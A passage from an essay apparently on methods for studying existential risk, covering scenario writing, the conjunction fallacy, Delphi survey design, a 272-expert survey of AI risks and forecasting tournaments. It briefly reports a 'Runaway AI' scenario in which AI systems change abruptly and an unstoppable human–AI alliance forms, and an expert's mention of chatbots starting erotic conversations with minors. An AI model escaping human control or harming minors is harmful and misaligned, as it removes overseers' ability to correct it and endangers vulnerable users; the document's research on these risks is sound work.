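The clustering has a similar limit, because conditions with similar scores don't necessarily fit together in one scenario. Accelerating Change, for example, has strong safety standards despite fierce international competition. Kilian and colleagues value such unusual combinations, perhaps rightly, but whoever writes the scenario then has to explain how the combination could arise. Their count of pairs also seems wrong, since they report 1,120 after removing redundant ones, but 47 conditions can form only 1,081 different pairs.

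### Checking the scenarios and writing them up

A consistency check should remove only impossible combinations and keep surprising ones. "Every country screens DNA orders" contradicts "one major country has no screening", so no scenario can contain both. But a scenario can contain both universal screening and an engineered pandemic, because someone could evade the screening. If the team deletes that pair because it seems unlikely, it will miss the kind of failure it set out to find.

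Someone who didn't write the scenarios should also check the order of events and the size of their effects. A cause has to come before its effect, and an event that affects one city needs some mechanism to harm the whole world. The checker can number and date the steps, and mark each as established fact, extrapolation or invention.

The narratives can then be short, as long as they keep these steps. They should have similar lengths and the same level of detail, so that a panel doesn't prefer one simply because it is better written. GO-Science advises against giving the writers' favourite scenario an attractive name and the one they dislike an ugly one. It also warns against purely utopian or dystopian futures, since the real one will probably mix good and bad. (Groups can write branching stories together, a technique that belongs with focus groups.)

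### The five Stanford scenarios for 2075

According to *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, Stanford's scenario writers moved back and forth between data and narrative and considered six disruptive factors: science and technology, social dynamics, ecological impact, health, economics and governance. They wrote versions of about 1,000 words as the basis for videos, and summaries of about 130 words for the survey. The summaries also appear on the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Extinction Scenarios for 2075* page, where their stated purpose is "to inspire discussion".

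| Scenario | What goes wrong | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Growth and Collapse | Nearly 30 years of rapid growth deplete resources, then a new energy technology causes a devastating blast | An extinction event |
| Climate Cataclysm | Famine, extreme weather, war and disease reinforce one another from the 2050s | 20% of the 2025 population remains, and extinction is likely within decades |
| World War III | A regional war that starts in 2055 turns nuclear | Nuclear winter, a steep fall in population and the collapse of global institutions |
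| Runaway AI | AI systems change abruptly around 2050, with help from the social groups that finance them | An alliance of humans and AI becomes unstoppable |
| Synthetic Biology Unleashed in the Wild | Laboratory leaks in 2047 and 2067 harm photosynthesis and drinking water | The planet succumbs |

The summaries leave out steps that readers need to judge them. In Growth and Collapse, an unexplained "X factor" causes the blast. Runaway AI omits what the unstoppable alliance does to everyone else, so it isn't clear whether humanity has lost its future or only has new rulers. An expert could find either story alarming without being able to say which of its steps she believes.

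Four of the five scenarios end in extinction or something close to it, and the fifth may end in a permanent loss of human control. The set is therefore useful for prompting discussion of the worst outcomes, but it lacks the contrast a researcher would need to learn what prevents them. GO-Science tests a policy by asking whether it would work in each scenario of a set. In the synthetic biology story, attempts to isolate the problem fail, and in the climate story rescue "does not look likely", so a policymaker can't use these stories to compare a good response with a bad one.

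The fixed endings are also a problem for surveys. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave experts a scenario in which governments and organisations continue their existing practices without adding safeguards against AI risks. The experts were left to judge the outcome, whereas the Stanford summaries supply it. A drawback of leaving the outcome open is that two experts who give the same answer may have imagined different pathways, but a follow-up question can uncover this.

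Undheim and Ahmad changed some of the endings when they turned the stories into curves. The disaster in Growth and Collapse originally began in 2071, but in the model the decline starts in 2050, which leaves time for a recovery by 2075. They also suggest that, on a purely economic view, the synthetic biology scenario need not end in extinction. The survey and the model therefore used the same names for different futures. Their results on Growth and Collapse are not directly comparable, because the scenario is an extinction in the survey and a depression in the model.

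The modelled synthetic biology scenario also has a problem with its dates. A food crisis begins in 2040, seven years before the first leak, and Undheim and Ahmad give no other cause for it. Listing the steps with their dates would have exposed this problem.

A simple fix would be to write each scenario twice. Both versions of the synthetic biology story would be identical until the 2047 leak, but in one, the affected country reports the leak within days and other countries help contain it. The researchers could then ask experts what would determine which version happens, which is more informative than asking whether the disaster sounds plausible.

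### Vivid stories and long lists

Adding detail to a story makes it more convincing but less probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. The second group typically gave a probability more than three times as high, although a suspension alone must be at least as likely as a suspension together with an invasion. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy.

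The synthetic biology story could be split into five steps: a breakthrough produces a dangerous compound, it leaks, containment fails, a second leak makes things worse, and the damage spreads worldwide. Suppose that each step has a 60% chance, given the ones before it. The probability of the whole story is then

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.078, or 7.8%

Every step in the story is more likely than not, so it reads smoothly, but the whole story has less than a one in ten chance of coming true. Adding that the second leak comes from a laboratory in Florida can only lower that chance.

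Each step's probability has to be estimated given the steps before it. If a failure of containment shows that laboratories everywhere are careless, a second leak becomes more likely. Raising the last three steps from 60% to 80% lifts the probability of the whole chain to 18%. An expert who judges each step as if the others had not happened could therefore greatly underestimate the probability of a connected chain, which matters especially for cascading risks.

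The 7.8% also covers only this scenario. A synthetic compound could devastate the planet in other ways, so the probability of the general outcome is higher. Listing those other ways and adding up their probabilities could instead make the estimate too high.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts who work through many scenarios can give them probabilities that add up to more than 100%. In one experiment, he and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow asked experts about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Experts who first divided its possible violent endings into more specific kinds judged a violent ending more likely than experts who considered violence as a single category. Dividing an outcome this way, called unpacking, gives people more vivid possibilities to imagine, and they tend to give each one some probability without taking enough away from the rest.

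Suppose a panel puts the risk of a catastrophic engineered pandemic at 5%. The organisers then divide it into five mutually exclusive causes: a laboratory accident, a state attack, a terrorist attack, a lone attacker, and anything else. If the panel gives each cause a modest 3%, its total estimate triples to 15% without any new evidence.

When panellists' estimates for separate causes add up to more than their estimate of the total, the larger number isn't necessarily wrong, because the list may include a cause they had forgotten. The organisers can investigate by asking half the panel for the total first and the other half for the separate causes first. They then show each panellist her total and the sum of her separate estimates, and ask her to reconcile them and say which she changed. The list has helped if she raises her total because she had never considered a lone attacker, but it had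 inflated her estimates if she only scales the separate ones down.

Kilian and colleagues' survey shows why the reconciliation is necessary. Respondents gave advanced AI a likelihood of 42% within 20 years, 66% in 20 to 40 years and 43% after that. These add up to 151%, though the periods barely overlap. Kilian and colleagues told respondents to judge each condition independently, so the numbers are acceptable as separate ratings, but the 66% can't be read as the probability that advanced AI arrives in that period.

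Training can help too. Collins recounts in *Better forecasting* that the organisers of a forecasting project taught some participants to develop scenarios, explore assumptions, and make the probabilities of all the options add up to 100%. This took less than an hour a year, so a study could easily give its panel similar training.

### Whether scenario planning works

Undheim looked for good practice in five long-running programmes. *In search of better methods for the longitudinal assessment of tech-derived X-risks* (2024) compares the scenarios of the oil company Shell, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the Seven Revolutions project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the Millennium Project's *State of the Future*, and the US National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040*. He interviewed practitioners and studied the published scenarios. These may be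 some of the case studies he had planned for the Stanford project.

He found that all five programmes base their narratives on strong data, keep to plausible scenarios rather than wild cards, and design a process to engage people with the results. For future work, especially on existential risk, he recommends a more uniform vocabulary, a theory of how change cascades through systems, more openness about methods, contributions from more disciplines, and scientific rigour throughout.

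The advice against wild cards is hard to apply to existential risk, because a study limited to what seems plausible today may exclude the most important danger. A reasonable compromise is to allow an unlikely starting event but require every later step to follow from it. The blast from an unexplained "X factor" would fail that test. Undheim's complaint about vocabulary is also open to dispute. Spaniol (2018), in *Defining scenario*, compared more than 400 full and partial definitions and found that researchers largely agree on what a scenario is. Researchers could still disagree about how to make one. Undheim and Ahmad, citing a 2023 review by Cordova-Pozo and Rouwette, report that methods vary enough for some to speak of "methodological chaos".

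Undheim relied on practitioners and their publications, so his comparison is better evidence of how the programmes work than of whether they improve decisions. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, found the same gap in the wider literature, most of which explains how to carry out scenario planning and presents it as effective but rarely offers robust evidence. The European Environment Agency gathered 52 pieces of evaluative research for a technical report and still described such research as scarce. It found that even well-made scenarios can fail to influence policy if they contain irrelevant information, lack support from key people, or don't account for how the institution works.

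Newer reviews have done more to organise the field than to test it. *Scenario planning for climate adaptation and management* (Oriol, Jorns and colleagues, 2024) drew on four systematic reviews to standardise how groups write climate scenarios together. *Scenario Planning in Organization* (2025) collected definitions, methods, advantages and disadvantages from 26 articles. The advantages that authors report can't establish that organisations with scenarios make better decisions than those without them.

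The forecasting training is closer to a real test, and Collins considers it a rare case in which teaching people to overcome their biases improved their judgement. But those forecasters answered questions whose outcomes the organisers could check. Their success is evidence for disciplined thinking about alternatives, but it is little evidence of whether a story set in 2075 helps anyone prevent a catastrophe.

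GO-Science concedes that it is hard to prove afterwards that a new idea or an avoided mistake came from a futures exercise. A team can make this easier by planning a comparison in advance. It could ask 60 experts to list pathways to a catastrophe, then give half of them the scenarios and the other half a plain summary of the same facts, and ask everyone to extend their lists. Judges who don't know what each expert read would count the coherent new pathways. If the scenario readers found no more than the others, the team would have good reason to doubt that the storytelling was worth the effort.

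## Running a modified Delphi survey

A Delphi survey collects judgements from experts without having them meet. Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and Nicholas Rescher developed the method early in the Cold War at Project RAND, a research group that worked for the US Air Force. In an early experiment that Dalkey and Helmer published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a set amount. Their answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first, and from 167 to 360 by the last of five questionnaires.

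The ratio of the highest answer to the lowest had fallen from 100 to about 2, but nobody could check whether the true number lay in that range. Existential risk researchers also can't check whether a panel has converged on the truth, so they have to design the survey to show why people changed their minds. The table lists the main design choices.

| Step | One option | The alternative | How to choose |
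|---|---|---|---|
| First round | Experts propose the items | Organisers prepare the items | Let experts propose them if nobody has a good list yet |
| Panel | 10 to 20 varied experts | 100 or more | Use a large panel to compare groups of experts |
| Contact | Written reasons only | Moderated discussion as well | Add discussion if experts may read the question differently |
| Timing | Fixed rounds | Real-time Delphi | Use real-time Delphi if answers are urgent |
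| Stopping | When the panel agrees | When answers stop changing | Stop on stability if the aim is an estimate |

### Defining the items

An item should name an event, its minimum size, a deadline and the conditions the panel should assume. For example, panelists could estimate the chance that an engineered pathogen will kill at least 10% of the world's population before 2075, under present precautions, rather than answer "How worried are you about engineered pathogens?", which specifies none of the four.

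In a classic Delphi survey, the organisers ask an open question in the first round and turn the replies into items. This can reveal risks they missed, but it takes an extra round and produces a long, untidy list. Preparing the items in advance saves time and makes answers comparable from the start. A good compromise is to prepare the items, invite additions in the first round, and have the panel rate the additions in the second.

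A pilot can catch badly set thresholds. Before surveying 272 AI experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Alexander Saeri and colleagues asked six experts to think aloud while completing a draft. The draft classed financial losses of 10 billion dollars or more as catastrophic. Some risks already exceed that every year, so they raised the threshold to 100 billion. But the level below, "severe", still ended at 10 billion, so a loss of 50 billion dollars fitted neither level. They kept the gap because a sixth level would have made the survey harder to answer.

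The survey should also be short. For each risk, Saeri and colleagues wanted probabilities for five levels of harm in two scenarios, vulnerability and responsibility ratings for seven kinds of actor, and vulnerability ratings for 14 industries. That makes 38 numbers per risk, or 912 for all 24. They reduced the work by having experts rate only the risks they knew about. But the experts said they knew about 8.4 risks on average, which still comes to about 320 numbers each.

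### Recruiting the panel

Gene Rowe and George Wright, psychologists who have reviewed much of the research on Delphi, recommended in 2001 a panel of 5 to 20 experts with varied knowledge. A larger panel gives a more precise average. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points with 15 people, 5 points with 60 and 2.5 points with 240. These margins cover only random variation in who joins. If the invitation mainly attracts people who are already worried, a larger panel won't correct that bias.

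The organisers should decide whom they need before they advertise. A panel on engineered pathogens might include virologists, hospital managers, intelligence analysts and people who study past epidemics, with a minimum number from each group. The organisers should also record how many people they invited. They should be wary of giving more weight to panellists who call themselves experts, because this can reward overconfidence.

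People who leave between rounds can change the result even if nobody changes an answer. Suppose 15 panellists put a risk at 2% and five put it at 20%, for an average of 6.5%. If four of the five worried panellists drop out, the average falls to 3.1%. The panel then seems less worried and more united only because it has lost most of its dissenters. The organisers should therefore compare rounds using only the people who answered both.

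### Collecting answers and feeding them back

Panellists should give their first answers, and their reasons, before they see anyone else's. For a probability, the organisers can ask for the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best estimate, so that each panellist considers evidence on both sides before choosing a number. Saeri and colleagues instead had experts divide 100 percentage points among the five levels of harm. This let an expert indicate that a technology will probably do little damage but has a small chance of doing a great deal.

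The organisers then show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons behind them, without names. The reasons matter more than the average. In an experiment that Rowe and Wright published in 1996, forecasters who saw other people's reasons changed their forecasts less than those who saw only statistics, but their changes tended to be improvements.

Saeri and colleagues gave their panel histograms of the ratings, summaries of the comments and the comments themselves. In their published example, a language model wrote the summary and the experts could open the full comments below it. Providing both is sensible, because a busy panellist may read only the summary, but a summary can leave out an unusual argument. Some panellists clearly read further. One expert was surprised that so few others thought the arts and recreation industry was at high risk from toxic content, and pointed to chatbots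 that had started erotic conversations with minors.

Some organisers add a discussion. In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), panellists answer privately, discuss their differences with a facilitator, then answer privately again. The facilitator doesn't push for agreement, and the organisers combine the final answers mathematically. Discussion is particularly useful for finding out when panellists have read a question differently. But it can weaken anonymity, and a confident speaker may sway the others, so if the panel has a clear hierarchy, the facilitator should run the discussion in writing, with panellists using code names.

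Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA in 2018 on 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. They randomly assigned 76 participants to eight groups and scored the answers once the outcomes were known. The combined judgements were almost always more accurate than individual ones, and feedback and discussion improved both. The test supports using IDEA where experts understand the system they are forecasting, although the reef events were much nearer and more ordinary than an existential catastrophe.

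A real-time Delphi survey replaces rounds with a website where panellists can see the group's current answers and revise their own at any time. This saves weeks of waiting, but the first panellists to log in see almost no answers, while those who log in late see a nearly finished result. Organisers can reduce this problem by hiding the group's answers until a panellist has submitted her own, and by saving every version of the answers.

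### When to stop

Many organisers stop when the panel reaches consensus, but they define consensus in different ways. Diamond and colleagues examined 100 Delphi studies in 2014 and found that the most common definition was a percentage of panellists who agreed, with a median threshold of 75%. Stopping at consensus is useful when the panel has to agree on something, such as the wording of a medical guideline, but it is a poor rule for estimating a risk. Experts may have good reasons to disagree, and the organisers would keep asking until some of them gave in.

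Stability is a better rule for estimates. One method from the 1970s compares the histograms from two rounds. Suppose 20 panellists choose among five levels of harm:

| Round | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 3 |

The differences add up to 4. Each panellist who changes their answer leaves one column and joins another, so halving the sum gives a net change of two people, or 10% of the panel. Under the original rule, a change below 15% counts as stable. But if one panellist moves from "minor" to "severe" and another moves the opposite way, the histogram stays the same, so the organisers should also count how many panellists changed their answers.

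Most teams fix the number of rounds in advance so that panellists know how much time to set aside. Rowe and Wright thought three rounds were generally enough. A team that does this should still report whether the answers had settled by the last round.

### When agreement is only conformity

Panellists' estimates can converge because they learned from each other, or because they moved towards the middle to fit in. Anonymity removes the pressure to please a powerful colleague, but panellists can still see where the majority stands.

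Around 1970, Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant showed how strongly reported group ratings can influence a panel. In a Delphi survey on the goals of a school of education, they told the panel that it had given a high rating to a goal it had actually rated low. The panel then rated that goal well above average. In a 1991 review, Fred Woudenberg concluded that Delphi panels reach consensus mainly through pressure to conform, and found no evidence that they reach it by sharing information.

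Some common procedures add to the pressure to conform. If only panellists with unusual answers have to explain themselves, they can avoid that work by moving towards the middle, so it is fairer to ask everyone for reasons. Organisers can test for conformity by splitting the panel at random and showing one half only the group's numbers and the other half only the reasons. If the half that sees only numbers converges as much as the other half, the convergence is weak evidence that anyone found a better argument.

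The final report should show where the experts disagree. If ten experts put a risk at 1% and ten put it at 30%, the average is 15.5%, which none of them believes. The organisers should show both groups, give each group's best argument, and let a member of each check the wording. They should also publish the first-round answers beside the final ones, so that readers can see whether the minority changed its mind, kept its view or left the survey.

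### The survey of 272 AI experts

Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds in September, October and November 2025. They invited 826 people from a database and through recommendations, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 panellists presumably came through a public self-nomination form and professional networks, where the researchers couldn't track how many people saw the invitation. Panellists needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. Of the 272 panellists, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds, a good result for such a demanding survey.

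The panel was large but not especially neutral. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than other experts, and that experts may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in. Of the 211 panellists who gave a region, 79% were in North America or Europe. The panel also overlaps with other sources on existential risk. The survey's contributing authors, many of whom served on the panel, include Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who reviewed the evidence on human extinction, and David Manheim, who interviewed disease specialists about a pandemic that kills a billion people. A team that treats their earlier work and this survey as independent sources may therefore count some opinions twice.

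Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the survey was in effect 24 overlapping panels of 34 to 163 members each. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). "Business as usual" means organisations and governments add no safeguards specific to AI, and "pragmatic mitigations" means they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

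| Risk | Experts claiming knowledge | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
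| Concentration of power | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

Under business as usual, the experts' average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

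The panel considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. The experts agreed most at the top of the scale, reaching consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The contrast is more striking because Saeri and colleagues required at least 90% of answers to fall within one point of the median, a range that covers only two answers at the top of the five-point scale but three in the middle. They also required a minimum share of experts to choose the median itself, given as more than 60% in the methods section but more than 50% in the supplement.

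The experts agreed less about priorities. Each could pick three of the 24 risks as top concerns, so with random picks, each risk would be chosen by about 12.5% of the experts. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%. Overreliance on AI came eighth on this list but 20th by severity, perhaps because the severity scale missed something that worried the experts.

The published results don't include a measure of how far answers moved between rounds. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an interactive chart of the findings, shows only the third round, so readers can't tell whether the feedback changed many minds or whether a single round would have produced much the same results. Small movements would be hard to interpret anyway, because the researchers pre-filled each expert's earlier answers, which made them easy to leave unchanged. The severity ratings may also have had less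 feedback than the others, since the supplement's example for severity comes from the third round only, while its example for vulnerability covers the second and third. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so anyone could calculate the movement if the files include the earlier rounds.

The written reasons helped by exposing two confusions that the researchers would otherwise have seen only as a wider spread of numbers. Experts couldn't agree on how to rate the welfare of AI systems, because the scale covered harm to people and institutions but not to AI. The researchers left that risk out of their main charts and warned readers not to treat its low ratings as a judgement that it is unimportant. Another expert asked whether the harm from biased AI should count in full or only where it exceeded the harm from whatever people would have used instead.

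### What the AI survey's percentages mean

Saeri and colleagues caution that their percentages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and there is no record of such catastrophes to check the percentages against. The researchers also call the 10% level a descriptive reference point and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk above or below it. False information could easily cross that level, since its interval runs from 8.9% to 18.1%.

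Readers can easily miss that the survey's probabilities are expert judgements. A headline in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary, states that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe, and only the sentence below it attributes this to experts' judgement. The summary and the paper also argue that many frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. This is a fair reason to investigate further. But the paper's examples of such frameworks come from dam safety, where engineers can study many dams and past failures, which are stronger evidence than a panel's beliefs about AI.

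The word "catastrophic" also covers very different outcomes. One expert who answered 20% might have been thinking of a costly cyberattack, and another of a pandemic or a global collapse of democracy. So none of the percentages is a probability of extinction, and estimating that probability requires methods suited to much smaller numbers.

Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the joint probability of the 18 risks, and they think the outcomes are probably correlated, so the separate estimates don't determine the chance of at least one catastrophe. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance and they were all independent, that chance would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If they were all names for the same catastrophe, it would be 10%.

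Mean severity can hide the outcomes that matter most. MIT FutureTech gives the example of an expert who assigns 20% to negligible harm, 30% to minor, 30% to substantial, 15% to severe and 5% to catastrophic. The mean is

0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55

Another expert could assign 35%, 25%, 10%, 10% and 20% to the same levels. Her mean is also 2.55, although she thinks a catastrophe is four times as likely. The mean treats each step on the scale as equally large, but "substantial" starts at one death and "catastrophic" at a million. A study of existential risk should therefore rank its items by the probability of the worst level and use the mean only as background.

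### The Stanford survey of 145 people

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's survey was much more open. It required no minimum experience and also invited people whom future risks might affect, though Undheim calls the 145 respondents an expert sample. Because the invitation was open, the response rate cannot be calculated. Respondents chose to answer a survey about human extinction, so they are not a random sample, and the margin of error of about 8 percentage points for a random sample of that size does not apply.

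Most of the survey's scenarios end in disaster by 2075, yet respondents were much more concerned about 2225 and beyond. Either a growing danger or a constant one could produce this pattern, because even a constant risk accumulates. If the yearly risk of extinction were 0.1%, the total risk from 2023 would be about 5% by 2075 and 18% by 2225. The organisers could have separated the two explanations by asking respondents for a probability for each period. Concern also depends on both how likely people think an event is and how much they care about it.

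Undheim includes a modified Delphi survey among the project's methods, but there is no public sign of a second round. The invitation describes a 20-minute survey, a possible 45-minute version later, and a multi-year follow-up for people who left an email address. It doesn't mention showing respondents the group's answers or letting them revise their own.

A modified Delphi survey can change how the rounds work, but it still needs rounds in which respondents get feedback and revise their answers. Without them, the survey is an ordinary opinion poll of interested people. The results may still be useful, particularly where respondents disagreed with the scenarios, but they lack whatever accuracy a panel gains from weighing other people's reasons. "First round of a planned Delphi survey" would have been a fair description.

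### How accurate Delphi surveys are

In 1974, Harold Sackman of RAND published a severe critique of Delphi, a method RAND itself had developed. He compared Delphi studies with the standards psychologists set for tests and questionnaires, and found vague questions, loosely chosen experts and little effort to check whether answers were reliable. He also thought that anonymity let panellists give careless answers without having to defend them, and that the procedure produced artificial agreement. He recommended that researchers stop using conventional Delphi until someone had established its scientific basis.

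Much of this criticism was about bad practice, which better questions and recruitment can fix. His worry about manufactured agreement is harder to answer, because it concerns the feedback itself. Later researchers tested the method by giving groups questions with known answers. In 1999 Rowe and Wright reviewed these experiments and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate judgements in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, Delphi groups were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured methods.

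If Delphi were no better than averaging, a result at least as lopsided as 12 to 2 would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The comparison with discussion groups is much weaker evidence, since a result at least as lopsided as 5 to 1 would occur by chance about 22% of the time. These counts also give small and large studies equal weight and ignore how much accuracy improved. Woudenberg's review eight years earlier had found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other ways of collecting judgements.

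Single successes can make Delphi look better than this. Basu and Schroeder reported in 1977 that a Delphi panel predicted a new product's sales over two years to within 3% or 4%, compared with errors of 10% to 15% for quantitative methods and about 20% for unstructured forecasts, but the panel was predicting something familiar. However, many of the experiments Rowe and Wright reviewed used students and general-knowledge questions, so the results may understate how well panels of real experts perform when they have useful reasons to exchange.

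A well-run Delphi survey is probably a little better than asking the same people once and averaging their answers, so it is worth using when the extra rounds are feasible. But nobody has tested Delphi on events as rare or as far ahead as human extinction by 2075, so using the method is not a reason to trust a panel's estimate of that risk. If the panellists all lack the relevant knowledge, exchanging reasons may make them more confident without making them more accurate.

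### Language models as panellists

Language models can answer a questionnaire in seconds, so organisers may want to add them to the panel or use them instead of human panellists. Forecasting questions test this more fairly than questions about existential risk, because their answers eventually become known. In a 2024 study, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues compared the combined forecasts of 12 language models with those of 925 people on 31 yes-or-no questions. They found no significant difference in accuracy, but with so few questions they could easily have missed a moderate one.

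They also tried something close to a Delphi round, giving two models the median human forecast and letting them revise their own. The models' accuracy improved by 17% to 28%, but averaging their original forecasts with the human ones was more accurate still. In moving towards the human median, the models had apparently lost some of their own information, as human panellists can.

Those models are from 2023 and today's are far more capable, so the exact scores are out of date. But a hundred simulated experts who all run on one model are still not independent. They share its training and its mistakes, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right. Organisers can use models to find ambiguous questions before the survey starts, or to argue against the majority between rounds. If organisers also want the models' estimates, they should collect them before showing the models any human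 answers, and report them separately from the panel's.

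## Eliciting and checking very small probabilities

The 272 AI experts could answer mostly in whole percentages, because their survey counted any outcome that killed more than a million people as catastrophic. Extinction is a much narrower outcome, and estimates of its probability range from several per cent to less than one in a million. For probabilities this small, the layout of a questionnaire can change an answer more than evidence does, and decades without a catastrophe do little to show which estimates were right.

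### How the answer format changes the answer

People like round numbers. A panellist who thinks an event very unlikely may write 1% because she never uses a smaller percentage, while another with the same belief writes 0. Suppose 100 panellists all believe that a risk is 0.01%, but 20 of them round it up to 1%. The average becomes about 0.21%, 21 times what any of them believes. The median stays at 0.01%, but it would rise to 1% if 60 panellists rounded up.

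A visual scale can reduce rounding. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) compared typed answers with answers marked on a line from 0% to 100%, with and without a magnifier. Both versions of the line led to fewer answers of 0%, 50% and 100%, especially among people who were less comfortable with numbers. But on a line 1,000 pixels wide, each pixel represents 0.1%, so nobody could mark 1 in 100,000 without a magnifier. A scale on which each step divides the probability by ten would suit existential risk better.

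Some surveys don't let people give a very small probability. According to *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, the lowest option in Randle and Eckersley's 2015 survey was 1%, labelled "No chance, almost no chance", so anyone who thought the chance was one in a million had to pick a number at least 10,000 times higher than they believed. Answers can still be unstable when a survey includes smaller options. Greenberg asked two samples of more than 200 people the same question, with 18 options, six of them below 1%. The median was 1% in one sample and 0.00001% in the other.

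Coarse scales also lose some of what good forecasters know. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which tries to forecast mass killings, describes research by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that scales with too few categories made geopolitical forecasts less accurate. Her co-author Jeffrey Friedman noted that finer scales helped most with very rare events.

The most dramatic effect of question format comes from surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use forecasts. It asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, it gave people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell by a factor of 750,000, to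 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

The direction of the change fits the finding in *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) that people generally see "1 in 20" as riskier than "5%". Someone who wants to express a faint worry may therefore choose a smaller probability when writing it as 1 in X. But this hardly explains a factor of 750,000. The Forecasting Research Institute had changed both the format and the examples at once, and readers who discussed the result under its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* disagreed about which mattered more. The institute could find out by randomly assigning people to four groups, using either format, with or without the examples.

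The lower answer isn't obviously better. An extinction risk of 1 in 15 million would be 125 times smaller than the estimated chance of a large asteroid impact in the coming century. For the risk to be that low, nearly all such impacts would have to leave survivors, and nuclear war, engineered pathogens and AI would have to add almost no risk. Most respondents had probably never thought about the question enough to have a stable estimate.

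An employee of the institute expected experts to be less sensitive to the format, because most of those it had surveyed already had considered views, but the follow-up covered only the public. Organisers should therefore ask panellists in both formats and have them reconcile the answers. Organisers should show the two answers side by side with the same denominator, because *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators. For example, "500 in a million" and "2 in a million" are easier to compare than "1 in 2,000" and "1 in 500,000".

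### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The institute's main study of these risks was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts on the risks or superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, though other summaries reverse these figures.

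The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning before giving their last answers. Nobody would be left to pay a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so the institute rewarded participants who wrote persuasive reasons or accurately predicted what others would answer. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* adds that forecasts of nearer events also counted towards the prizes.

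"Catastrophe" meant that at least 10% of humanity would die within five years, and "extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people would remain. The table gives the median estimates.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
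| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. But the two disagreements are about equally large when measured as ratios. The ratio is usually the better measure for small risks, because a policy that halves the risk of nuclear extinction is worth 7.4 times as much on the experts' estimate as on the superforecasters'.

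Estimates differ even in how they rank the risks. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction from engineered pathogens was 0.01%, about a seventh of their median for nuclear war. Toby Ord's estimate of the existential risk from engineered pathogens is about 33 times his estimate for nuclear war. His definition of existential risk covers more than extinction, but that alone would hardly reverse the order.

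The institute reports that four months of discussion changed few minds, even among the most active participants. In the peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people may have looked for evidence to confirm their views because no outcome was likely to embarrass them soon.

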